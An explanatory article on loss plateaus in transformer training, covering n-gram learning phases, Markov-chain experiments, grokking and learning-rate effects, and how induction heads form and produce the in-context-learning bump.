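# Loss plateaus and staged learning in transformer training

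## What is a loss plateau, and what does its height tell you?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or symbols in toy experiments) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that followed and adjusts the network's parameters to give that token a little more probability next time. This lowers the loss, a number that is smaller when the network gives the true token more probability. The loss often falls fast, then hardly moves for a long stretch, then falls again, sometimes steeply. The flat stretch is called a plateau, and the fall that ends it is called a drop.

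For language models the loss is nearly always cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct next token | tokens so far)

When the loss is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats on that token. The loss is 0.693 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 at 0.01. Lower is better, but the loss usually can't reach zero because most data contain some randomness that no model can predict.

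The training algorithm is some version of gradient descent. At each step it takes a batch of sequences, finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would lower the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters in that direction by a distance scaled by the learning rate. Training loss is the loss on the training sequences, and validation or test loss is the loss on held-out sequences. A wide gap between them usually means that the model has memorised particulars of its training data. Language-model pretraining mostly draws fresh text at every step, and Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that there is no gap between training and test loss under that condition.

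Attention heads matter more for plateaus than the transformer's other components. For each position in the sequence, an attention head assigns weights to earlier positions and copies information from them according to those weights, which form an attention map. The rest of the network processes each position separately, so a prediction can use information from an earlier token only through an attention head.

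The literature uses "phase" and "stage" loosely. Here, a phase is any stretch of training with a recognisable character, whether or not it has sharp boundaries. A stage is a phase that differs from its neighbours and has a boundary one can locate. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, note that "learning curve" can mean either performance against training set size or loss against training steps. They reserve "training curve" for the plot against steps, which is the kind of curve where plateaus appear.

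### A two-token example

If a predictor can use only part of the available information, its average loss can't be lower than the entropy of the next token given that part. It reaches this minimum only by outputting the true probabilities given that part. So if a model's loss plateaus exactly at the minimum for some limited kind of information, a natural guess is that the model has learned to use that information and nothing more.

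The standard limited predictors are n-gram predictors, which predict the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens. The unigram predictor (n=1) uses no context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. The bigram predictor (n=2) uses the current token to predict the next one.

In a simple language with two tokens, A and B, B follows A with probability 0.1, and A follows B with probability 0.3. Sequences in this language are first-order Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) studied transformers on such sequences in *Attention with Markov*. In the long run, switches from A to B and from B to A must be equally frequent, so the share of A is 0.3/(0.1+0.3) = 0.75, since 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25 × 0.3.

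A network that knows nothing gives each token 0.5 and pays ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The unigram predictor gives A 0.75 and B 0.25 every time, and pays

−(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562.

The bigram predictor knows the current token. After an A its average cost is 0.325 nats, after a B (a less predictable situation) it is 0.611, and weighting these by how often A and B occur gives

0.75 × 0.325 + 0.25 × 0.611 = 0.397.

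No model can have a lower average loss than the bigram loss, because in this language tokens before the current one add no information about the next. The unigram loss is 0.166 nats higher. This difference is the mutual information between neighbouring tokens, which is how much knowing the current token reduces the average loss on the next one.

| Predictor | Probability of B after A | Probability of B after B | Loss (nats) |
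|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Unigram | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| Bigram | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.397 |
| Timid repeater | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.562 |

If a model learned the first three rules in order, its loss would start near 0.693, fall to a plateau at 0.562, and then fall to 0.397 and stay there. The plateau at 0.693 might be too short to see, since the unigram rule is very easy for the network to implement. Makkuva and colleagues construct it by hand by setting the output weights to zero and using a single bias term to represent the token frequency.

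In transformers with two or more layers, Makkuva and colleagues saw the loss settle at the unigram value, then fall to the bigram value some iterations later. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, show more plateaus on a harder task, where the model must estimate the n-gram statistics anew from each sequence.

The last row of the table shows that predictors with equal loss can make different predictions. The "timid repeater" assigns probability 0.609 to the current token coming again, whichever token it is. Its loss is 0.562 nats, the same as the unigram predictor's, but after a B the unigram predictor favours A at 0.75 while the repeater favours B. The loss curve alone can't distinguish them, even though the repeater already uses context. However, a loss of 0.5 on enough test data rules out every predictor that ignores context, since none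 of them can get below 0.562.

Averaging the loss over positions makes a plateau's height even harder to interpret. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on a "moving-window sum". The model reads 16 numbers and has to output the first unchanged, then the sum of each later number and the one before it, modulo 17. While the loss was flat, the model already got the first output right but did badly on the other fifteen. Someone looking only at the plateau's height might have concluded that the model had half-learned all sixteen.

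A model's predicted probabilities are much better evidence that it is a unigram predictor than the height of its loss curve. Makkuva and colleagues examined these probabilities in one-layer models whose loss had settled at the unigram value. They plotted the model's prediction at many positions that shared the same current token, and found that it matched the overall token frequency at every position, regardless of the earlier tokens.

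### Grokking, double descent, learning-rate drops and failed runs

In the moving-window experiment, every batch contained 256 new sequences and the learning rate was constant. Training and test loss were nearly identical. Both stalled from roughly step 50 to step 150 and then fell. "Plateau" here means this pattern, though several other things look similar at a glance.

Grokking is the phenomenon people most often confuse with a loss plateau. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took close to a million, with very little improvement before step 100,000. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling, so it was not flat either. The model fit its training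 data long before it learned a general rule, whereas a model on a plateau has not yet fit even its training data. Gopalani and Hu distinguish the two by the data used, since grokking needs a fixed dataset that the model can memorise, and a model that sees only fresh samples has no such set. The boundary is not sharp, though, because the training and validation curves tended to track each other more closely when Power and colleagues used larger training sets. Usage also varies, and Varre and colleagues list grokking among their examples of plateaus.

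Double descent involves a rise in test error. For *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through the same dataset, with some labels deliberately wrong. For large enough models, test error fell, rose around the point where the model could fit nearly all its training examples, including the mislabeled ones, and then fell again. The effect was strongest with wrong labels in the data. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) concludes, from a solvable model and experiments on deep networks, that double descent over training time requires a critical amount of noise. Nakkiran and colleagues also describe a "plateau" in test error when the labels are clean, but the one they show for image classifiers appears as model size varies, so it is not a flat stretch of a training curve.

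A change in learning rate can by itself make the loss drop. Training schedules commonly raise the rate over the first few thousand steps (warmup) and lower it later, either gradually along a cosine curve or by holding it constant and reducing it near the end. Luo and colleagues found that a simple power law fits the loss curve well when pretraining uses a constant rate, and that lowering the rate reduces the loss further, roughly in proportion to the size of the rate cut. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) suggests an explanation in which the loss surface resembles a river valley. At a high rate, the parameters move along the river but also bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss high. Lowering the rate lets them settle towards the water, so the loss now reflects the progress they had already made along the river. A long shallow stretch followed by a fall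 when the schedule changes is therefore weak evidence that the model has just learned something new. Whether the schedule caused the drop is easy to check by comparing their timing or by repeating the run at a constant rate.

A failed run can look exactly like a plateau for as long as it lasts. Makkuva and colleagues produced such runs on purpose. They trained one-layer transformers with tied weights, meaning that the same parameters encode the input tokens and produce the output scores, on a chain that switches with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8. By the formulas above, the unigram loss for that chain is 0.666 and the bigram loss is 0.619. The model's loss settled at the unigram value and stayed there. They proved that with tied weights, whenever the two switching probabilities add up to more than one, the loss surface has a bad local minimum there, meaning a point that no small change of the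 parameters improves on, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. When they untied the weights, the same point became a saddle point, where the gradient is still zero but some direction leads downhill, and training reached the bigram value. A follow-up, *Local to Global* (2024), examines how the starting parameters decide between the two outcomes.

Adding layers fixed the problem for these chains, but not for all chains. When the next token depended on the token before last and not on the current one, Makkuva and colleagues found that models of every depth they tried settled on predicting the token frequencies, unless the researchers restricted attention to a shorter window of recent tokens. In all of these cases, an observer halfway through training could not have told from the loss alone whether it would drop. A flat stretch can be identified as a plateau only after the loss drops,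 so a run that someone stopped early may also have been on a plateau.

### Where plateaus appear

The clearest cases come from small models trained on tasks with exact answers. Gopalani and Hu found that the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly when models were trained to compute running sums, permute a sequence, count how often each element occurs, or add multi-digit numbers. During the addition plateau, the model got only the final carry digit right. Copying and reversing a sequence produced only very brief plateaus.

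Plateaus also appear in tasks that require a model to learn from examples in its input. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), each context contained two of five possible labels. The network first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the context. The loss then fell abruptly to near zero, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Guessing evenly among five labels gives a loss of 1.609 nats, and guessing evenly between two gives 0.693, so a model that has ruled out the absent labels but still guesses between the other two should plateau near 0.693.

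The most striking example in natural language comes from masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden words in a text rather than continue it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that the loss of BERT-Base, a widely used masked language model, fell steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The drop came in this same period across several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's initial parameters and data order).

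In ordinary next-token pretraining, by contrast, the loss curve is mostly smooth, with at most a small bump early on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies this bump as the only place where the curve is not convex. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues that the average loss can fall smoothly even when the model learns single tokens abruptly.

Such curves do show an early slowdown. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) examined models from 14 million to 7 billion parameters and found that, on log-log axes, the loss follows a steep, nearly straight line and then a much shallower one, with the bend between about 3,700 and 6,000 steps. For the smallest model, the bend came at a loss of 4.05, and doubling the number of steps after that cut the loss by less than 1%. On an ordinary plot,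 this could easily pass for a plateau, but it lacks the drop that ends one. The model finished at a loss of 3.88, still on the shallow line.

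## What do language models learn first?

A language model's predictions first come to resemble token frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then the probabilities from longer n-grams. Researchers have repeatedly found this order by comparing models' predictions with those of n-gram predictors at a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In ordinary pretraining, the average loss falls too smoothly to reveal this order.

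### Successive peaks

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) makes the widest comparison. It covers 1,418 model instances, counting every checkpoint of every run separately. Most came from Pythia, a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and public checkpoints, or from open replications of GPT-2. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen also trained 18 small models of their own: six Pythia transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV are non-transformer architectures that carry information forward in a running state and have no attention heads.

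The test set held about 78,000 English words, each in a sentence that none of the models had seen in training. For each word, Michaelov and colleagues recorded the log-probability from each model and from n-gram predictors, with n from 1 to 5, built from counts in that model's training corpus. If a five-word sequence never occurred in the corpus, they used the last four words with a penalty, and so on down to single words. They computed the correlation between each model's log-probabilities and those of each predictor.

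The correlation with the unigram predictor peaked first and then declined, while the correlation with the bigram predictor was still rising. The bigram correlation peaked next, followed by those for n = 3, 4 and 5 in order. The pattern appeared in all three architectures and at every size, though the larger models moved further from the low-order predictors afterwards. Random seeds hardly mattered. From step 80 on, any two of the 18 small models correlated with each other at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. The order therefore seems likely to come mostly from the next-token task and the text, not from anything special about attention.

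The timing was less regular. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, while larger GPT-2 models generally went through it later. The amount of training text did not explain the timing any better than the number of training steps did.

Michaelov and colleagues also asked how much of a model's behaviour simple rules can explain. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its semantic similarity to the preceding words. They measured similarity using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The regression explained up to 98% of the variance.

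The three quantities fit best when the influence of frequency was at its peak, with a fit of 86% to 98% depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply, though it stayed above 50% even for the largest models. The 98% figure therefore describes a language model when its behavior is simplest, and the three quantities leave much of what a fully trained model does unexplained.

### What the correlations can and can't show

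Two predictors can be highly correlated and still assign different probabilities. Suppose a model gives three words log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −4, and the unigram predictor gives them −2, −4 and −8. The correlation is 1, but the model's average loss on these words is half the unigram predictor's. The correlation is also computed only from the probabilities given to the words that came next, so it doesn't reflect how the model spread the remaining probability.

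Overlap between the predictors is a bigger problem. Common words tend to have high bigram and 5-gram probabilities too, so a model that learns only word frequencies will correlate better with all three measures. Semantic similarity also overlaps with frequency. With one of the two sets of word embeddings, it correlated with log frequency at 0.67 to 0.69, and its correlation with the models' predictions peaked at about the same time as unigram probability's did.

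The regression estimates the influence of each quantity while holding the others fixed. While the weight on frequency was rising, the weight on 5-gram probability dipped slightly below zero. The frequency weight then fell as the 5-gram weight rose. If the models had been learning both kinds of statistic from the start, the 5-gram weight should have risen immediately. Similarity to the whole preceding context also had an independent influence, which appeared early, alongside that of frequency. This complicates the picture slightly, because such similarity isn't an n-gram statistic.

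Chang and Bergen (2021) had encountered the overlap problem earlier, in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, and used a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. It is the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the tokens follow another, and it is zero only if the two are identical.

In the two-token language from the previous section, the uniform predictor's divergence from the true bigram probabilities is 0.297 nats, and the unigram predictor's is 0.166. Because the unigram and bigram predictions overlap, a model that moves from uniform guessing to token frequencies gets much closer to the bigram predictor without learning anything about pairs.

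Chang and Bergen found that all four models they trained (GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network) approached the unigram distribution early in training. They attributed this to frequency learning. The models' later behavior needs another explanation. They began to move away from the unigram distribution while still approaching the bigram distribution, and then moved away from that as well.

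They argued that a transformer has no architectural reason to favour neighbouring tokens, because its position embeddings start out random. This is right for BERT, which needs attention to find a masked word's neighbours, but less convincing for GPT-2, which predicts each next token at the current token's position and so can learn bigrams without attention. BERT's bigram phase is therefore more surprising than GPT-2's.

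In their curves for individual words, uniform guessing gave every word a loss of 14.9 bits, which corresponds to roughly 30,000 equally likely tokens. "Lollipop" is rarer than one token in 30,000, so a model that learns token frequencies should get worse at predicting it. Early in training, the loss on "lollipop" did rise towards the value expected from a unigram predictor, which uses only token frequencies. General improvement can't explain this rise.

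*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) extended the comparison to 5-grams, using five GPT-2 runs with 222 checkpoints each. The runs came closest to the unigram predictor around step 1,000, and then to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictors in turn. They were most similar to one another at almost exactly the unigram point, drifted apart slightly until they neared the 5-gram point, and then converged again. It makes sense that they agreed most at the unigram point, because there is only one way to match token frequencies.

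### Testing models on text with no context to use

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) set out to test the distributional simplicity bias, the general claim that networks fit low-order statistics of their data before higher-order ones. They measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on two kinds of artificial text. For the first, they drew each token independently according to its overall frequency in Pythia's training corpus. For the second, they used bigram probabilities.

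On the first kind of text, the unigram predictor is the best possible one. Context carries no information, and a model that uses it anyway will make mistakes. The two-token language again gives exact values:

| Predictor | Loss on the real language (nats) | Loss on unigram text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Unigram | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Bigram | 0.397 | 0.739 |

After an A, the bigram predictor gives B a probability of only 0.1. In the unigram text, B still follows A a quarter of the time, and the predictor's loss is high each time it does. A model that passed through the three predictors in turn would improve steadily on the real language. On the unigram text, its loss would follow a U shape, falling at first and then climbing past its starting value. The loss would be lowest when the model was closest to the unigram predictor.

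The Pythia models' loss followed such a U-shaped curve on both kinds of text, though it rose less than it had fallen. It reached its lowest point between steps 64 and 256, earlier on the unigram text than on the bigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. The loss would not have risen if the models had kept improving at everything, and it would not have risen on the bigram text if they had learned the bigram probabilities and stopped there. The models must have come close to each simple predictor and then started applying patterns from real text to sequences that lacked them. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with other seeds and, for the two small models they retrained, with a much longer warmup. Neither changed the overall shape much, so the learning-rate schedule is an unlikely cause.

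After about step 1,000, the loss on the artificial text fell again. The models may have learned to pick up the statistics of a long enough sequence while reading it, rather than going back to their earlier predictions. This would in effect make them in-context n-gram predictors, which take their counts from the current sequence. Belrose and colleagues found some support for this in the 12-billion-parameter model. Early in training, its loss was the same at every position in a sequence, but later in training, its loss was lower at later positions. They treat this evidence as correlational. In the smaller models, the loss eventually started to rise again, which they suspect is a form of forgetting.

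The U-shaped loss curves show models moving on from unigrams and bigrams, but they don't show the same for longer n-grams. On text generated from 3-gram and 4-gram statistics, the loss never rose, although the 3-gram curve levelled off at around the time the unigram and bigram losses rose. The evidence for longer n-grams comes from the correlation peaks instead.

### Where the bigrams are in the network

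Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, investigated whether a model retains bigram information after its predictions stop resembling bigram predictions. They froze Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to a billion parameters and searched each one for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when the others were set to zero. They left the token embeddings and normalisation weights unchanged.

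Every model contained a set of weights that approximated a bigram predictor. The set had about 10 million weights regardless of the model's size, and its loss on individual tokens had a correlation above 0.95 with the bigram predictor's. In the billion-parameter Pythia, 0.17% of the weights were enough. The largest share of them lay in the first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. This location makes sense because a bigram prediction needs only the current token.

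The subnetworks persisted after the bigram phase. In the billion-parameter Pythia, the subnetwork matched the bigram predictor best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. The bigram information then became slightly harder to isolate: a subnetwork of half a million weights had a correlation of 0.949 with the bigram predictor at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. Later learning thus seems to build on the bigram predictor and partly reuse its weights, without replacing it. This is consistent with the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, in which word frequency still influenced the predictions after they had accounted for 5-gram probability.

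Searching for a subset of weights is itself a kind of training, so it can produce a function that the model never used. Chang and Bergen found fairly good bigram subnetworks even in randomly initialised models, especially after they put in embeddings from a trained model. They got more convincing evidence that the model uses the subnetwork by removing it from a fully trained model. The text collapsed into repetitions of one frequent token, whereas removing a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect.

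### Why bigrams come so early

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculate how the first steps of gradient descent change a transformer's weights. Their transformer has attention layers but no feed-forward blocks, and its weights start at or near zero. They expand the gradient in powers of the learning rate and keep the leading term, which is the largest early in training.

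At the start, the model gives every token in the vocabulary V the same probability, 1/|V|. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the difference between predicted and actual frequencies. So the first step raises the score of token j after token i in proportion to how much more often that pair occurs than uniform guessing implies:

B(i, j) = P(i) · P(j | i) − P(i)/|V|

In the two-token language, the quantity B is +0.30 for token A after A and −0.30 for token B after A. After token B, it is +0.05 for another B and −0.05 for A. The second pair is smaller in magnitude partly because token B is rarer, so the model trains on fewer examples of what follows it.

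The output weights, which hold the bigram statistic, grow faster than the other weights. After s steps at learning rate η, they have grown in proportion to sη. The value weights, which determine what an attention head copies, grow roughly as (sη)²/2, and the weights that determine which positions it attends to grow roughly as (sη)⁴/8. If sη is 0.02, these factors are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. The last group grows slowest because the choice of positions affects the loss only through what the head copies and how the output weights use the copy, and both start close to zero.

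The slower weights also combine statistics that no n-gram predictor uses. One is a context statistic, which measures how often one token appears anywhere before another, as "pond" does before "fish". Another is interchangeability, which links tokens that follow similar words, such as "happy" and "sad". Both could help explain why semantic similarity appeared so early in the regressions, though nobody has tested that connection directly.

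Unlike the experiments, the theory does not predict a period of pure frequency learning before the model learns bigrams. In the example above, the model leans towards B after a B from the first step, whereas the unigram predictor would favour A. However, the simplified network lacks the bias term that makes token frequencies so easy to learn. The theorem's guarantee is also brief. For a three-layer model reading 200 tokens at a learning rate of 0.005, it holds for only about five steps, and the predictions are still almost uniform at that point.

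In practice the formulas held up for much longer. Im and colleagues trained such a model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and a learning rate ten times higher. They scored how closely the direction of the real weights matched the prediction, with 1 for a perfect match. The score was still above 0.7 after 100 passes through the data, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 nats (uniform guessing) to 5.35. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, they could compare only the relations between tokens that the weights imply. These closely matched the predictions at early checkpoints in nearly all layers, then diverged from them, starting with the lower layers.

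### An order without boundaries

The correlations rise and fall gradually, and the curve for one n-gram predictor has already risen substantially before the previous one has come down, so these are not separate stages. Michaelov and colleagues reasonably call them phases. They had Pythia checkpoints only at steps such as 512, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, so they could place a peak only to within about a factor of two and would have missed a sudden change between two checkpoints.

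Text generated by the GPT-2 runs of Chang and colleagues shows how much the phases overlap. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop, much as one would expect from a unigram predictor when sampling favours the most probable tokens. The runs correlated best with the unigram predictor around step 1,000, but they were already using context by then. At that step, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first", which a true unigram predictor would almost never produce under the same sampling.

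All these studies use English or mostly English text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize researchers for routinely drawing conclusions about language models in general from such evidence, and the criticism applies here. Languages differ in how much they rely on word order and word endings, so the bigram phase might well be longer or shorter in languages other than English.

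When transformers are trained on Markov chains, the average loss pauses at the unigram or bigram value. The n-gram studies also don't show this happening in language models. The closest thing to a plateau is in the loss curves for single words. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that these tend to level off near the loss implied by the word's frequency, so a curve with two drops fits them better than a curve with one. Because models learn common words earlier than rare ones, these pauses come at different times and could easily vanish from the average.

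## Which abilities arrive with a visible drop in the loss?

Most of what a language model learns causes no visible drop in its average loss, but two exceptions are well documented. When a next-token model learns to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text, its loss briefly falls faster. The loss of BERT, a masked language model, drops steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, starting when some attention heads begin to link grammatically related words.

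### How an induction head copies

Copying of this kind relies on two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a model has read the tokens K Q Z K and must predict the next one. Q followed K last time, so Q is a good guess. To make that guess, the model has to find the earlier K and then read the token after it.

The head in the earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward. Each position then holds its own token and a mark for its predecessor:

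| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none |
| 2 | Q | "after K" |
| 3 | Z | "after Q" |
| 4 | K | "after Z" |

The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 4 the current token is K, so this head searches for the mark "after K" and finds it at position 2. It then copies the token there, which raises the probability of Q. Attention heads search by comparing vectors. The current position supplies a query, each position it can attend to supplies a key, and the head gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query.

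The rule doesn't depend on what K and Q are, so it works even for tokens that never occurred together in training. Researchers therefore test for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives from each repeated token to the position just after that token's earlier occurrence.

A one-layer transformer can't use this circuit, because the induction head needs information written by an earlier layer. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, compared one- and two-layer transformers on artificial text. They generated characters from Shakespeare's bigram statistics, except that each of a few "trigger" characters had a fixed successor within a sequence, which they drew anew for every sequence. After a trigger's first occurrence, two-layer transformers predicted its successor with over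 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in all sequences, and with 95% if the triggers varied. One-layer transformers reached about 55%.

### The bump in next-token training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic linked this circuit to the loss curve in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the loss of their models with more than one layer fell more steeply than just before or just after. The loss was already falling before this bump, so the earlier period was a plateau only in a weak sense. One-layer models had no bump, and among small models, the loss curves of deeper and one-layer models first separated at this point. The bump did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate.

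Prefix-matching scores and in-context learning both jumped in the same window. Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it, and it stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models.

Changes in how well the models predicted single tokens closely fit the copying rule. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared once. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" in the paragraph came before "Dursley". A general improvement in language modelling would not have made "Potter" harder to predict.

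Induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, and they acknowledged that something else could have produced both changes. The models might, for example, have learned to combine layers at that point, which would help many circuits at once.

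They therefore changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j−1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The mixing replaces the previous-token head, so an induction head needs no help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models had failed to develop it because they lacked the circuit.

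They also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward blocks, nearly all in-context learning came from the induction heads. They had no such removals for their full-scale models, so they rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

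### Does the bump mark in-context learning or only copying?

Answering this question requires intervening in training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text from the same initial parameters. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already present in the context, since those are the tokens an induction head can predict. These made up 31.7% of all tokens.

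By step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the altered model's failure. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads rose abruptly to prefix-matching scores above 80%. Only one head in the altered model did so, and it took 1,800 steps. The altered model's in-context learning score, measured between the 50th and 500th tokens, never jumped.

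Yet the altered model developed other kinds of in-context learning at about the same time as the ordinary one. Şahin and colleagues tested both on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. In some tasks the right answer often appeared among the examples, which rewards copying. After the researchers removed those cases, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%.

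These accuracies are low, and the main comparison used only one seed, though two further runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The altered model also retained some ability to copy, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without induction heads altogether, but it does make the broad interpretation of the bump hard to defend. The sudden gain seems to come mostly from literal repetition, which is common in real text, and the score based on the 50th and 500th tokens mostly tracks that repetition too.

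At step 5,000, the altered model had a validation loss of 3.76 nats per token, against 2.67 for the ordinary model. Part of this gap probably comes from a learned tendency to avoid repetition, so the gap probably overstates how much copying lowers the loss. The altered model's accuracy on repeated natural text declined during training, and six of its ten best prefix-matching heads lowered the probability of the token they found.

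### Why the two parts delay each other

A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer searches for those marks. Each head does little to lower the loss without the other. Gradient descent strengthens a head only when a small change to that head lowers the loss, so it strengthens neither one much while the other is missing.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, quantified this for a small classification task. The input is a list of eight items, each followed by its label, and then a target item of the same class as one of the eight. The model must output the target's label. There are 32 labels, so random guessing gives a loss of ln 32, or 3.47 nats. Two-layer models first learned to pick randomly from the eight labels in the context, which gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. They improved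 slowly during this phase, and then their accuracy rose abruptly to nearly perfect. The attention patterns of an induction circuit appeared in both layers when accuracy jumped.

He reproduced the jump with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. In it, β is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, α is how strongly the second layer matches the target to the marks, and ξ is how well the output layer turns a label it receives into a prediction of that label. With eight pairs and 32 labels, the formula is

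L = ln(1 + 7e^(−z) + 24e^(−z′))

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 16),  z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 16),  y = αe^β/(e^β + 8)

Here z is the correct label's lead over the other seven labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the 24 labels not in the context.

If ξ is zero, the loss is 3.47 nats whatever the attention layers do. With ξ at 50 and both α and β at zero, the loss is 2.23, close to the loss from guessing among the eight labels. Raising only β to 5 doesn't change the loss, because no later head uses the marks. Raising only α to 1 lowers it by 0.30 nats, to 1.93, while raising both lowers it by 2.11, to 0.12.

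"Useless apart" is slightly too strong, because in this example the second layer can start learning before the first is trained. An untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly, so some of it (a ninth, in this formula) lands on the previous token. This gives the second layer a weak signal to learn from. The output layer therefore improves first, then the matching, and then the first layer, with the last two speeding each other up. Reddy describes the result as a cliff in the loss surface.

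The slow phase is useful because picking a random label from the context trains the output layer. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels and putting all eight in every context, so that picking one at random was no better than guessing. Only two of six runs then learned the induction solution, and the other four converged to a worse one.

Bietti and colleagues found a matching order in their Shakespeare experiments, where the models learned the ordinary bigrams quickly and the sequence-specific successors later. To see which weights depended on which, they froze some of them for the first 300 steps. The attention weights learned nothing until the output weights of the second attention layer had learned to map a copied token to the right prediction. Those output weights could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence, because a trigger's successor is certain to be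 in the context, while other characters may be absent. After that, it was easier to learn the second layer's attention before the first layer's than the other way round. Learning thus ran backwards from the output, much as in the calculations of Im and colleagues, where the output weights grow fastest and the attention weights slowest.

The most direct test of the delay is to force parts of the circuit to produce the correct internal signals from the first training step, and train the rest. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used this method, called "clamping", in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, on the task where the loss plateaus at 0.693 nats while the model guesses between two labels.

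| Part supplied from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Smooth fall with no plateau |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth fall |

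Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts interact: marking, matching and copying. The model learns each one smoothly, or nearly so, when the others are already in place. When the researchers raised the number of possible labels, copying became much harder to learn and the drop came later, but matching was unaffected. Earlier accounts had concentrated on marking and matching and assumed that copying was easy. Raising the number of item classes slowed matching but did not affect copying. The plateau and drop occur because the parts multiply one another's effects, which also produces a plateau and drop in simple equations.

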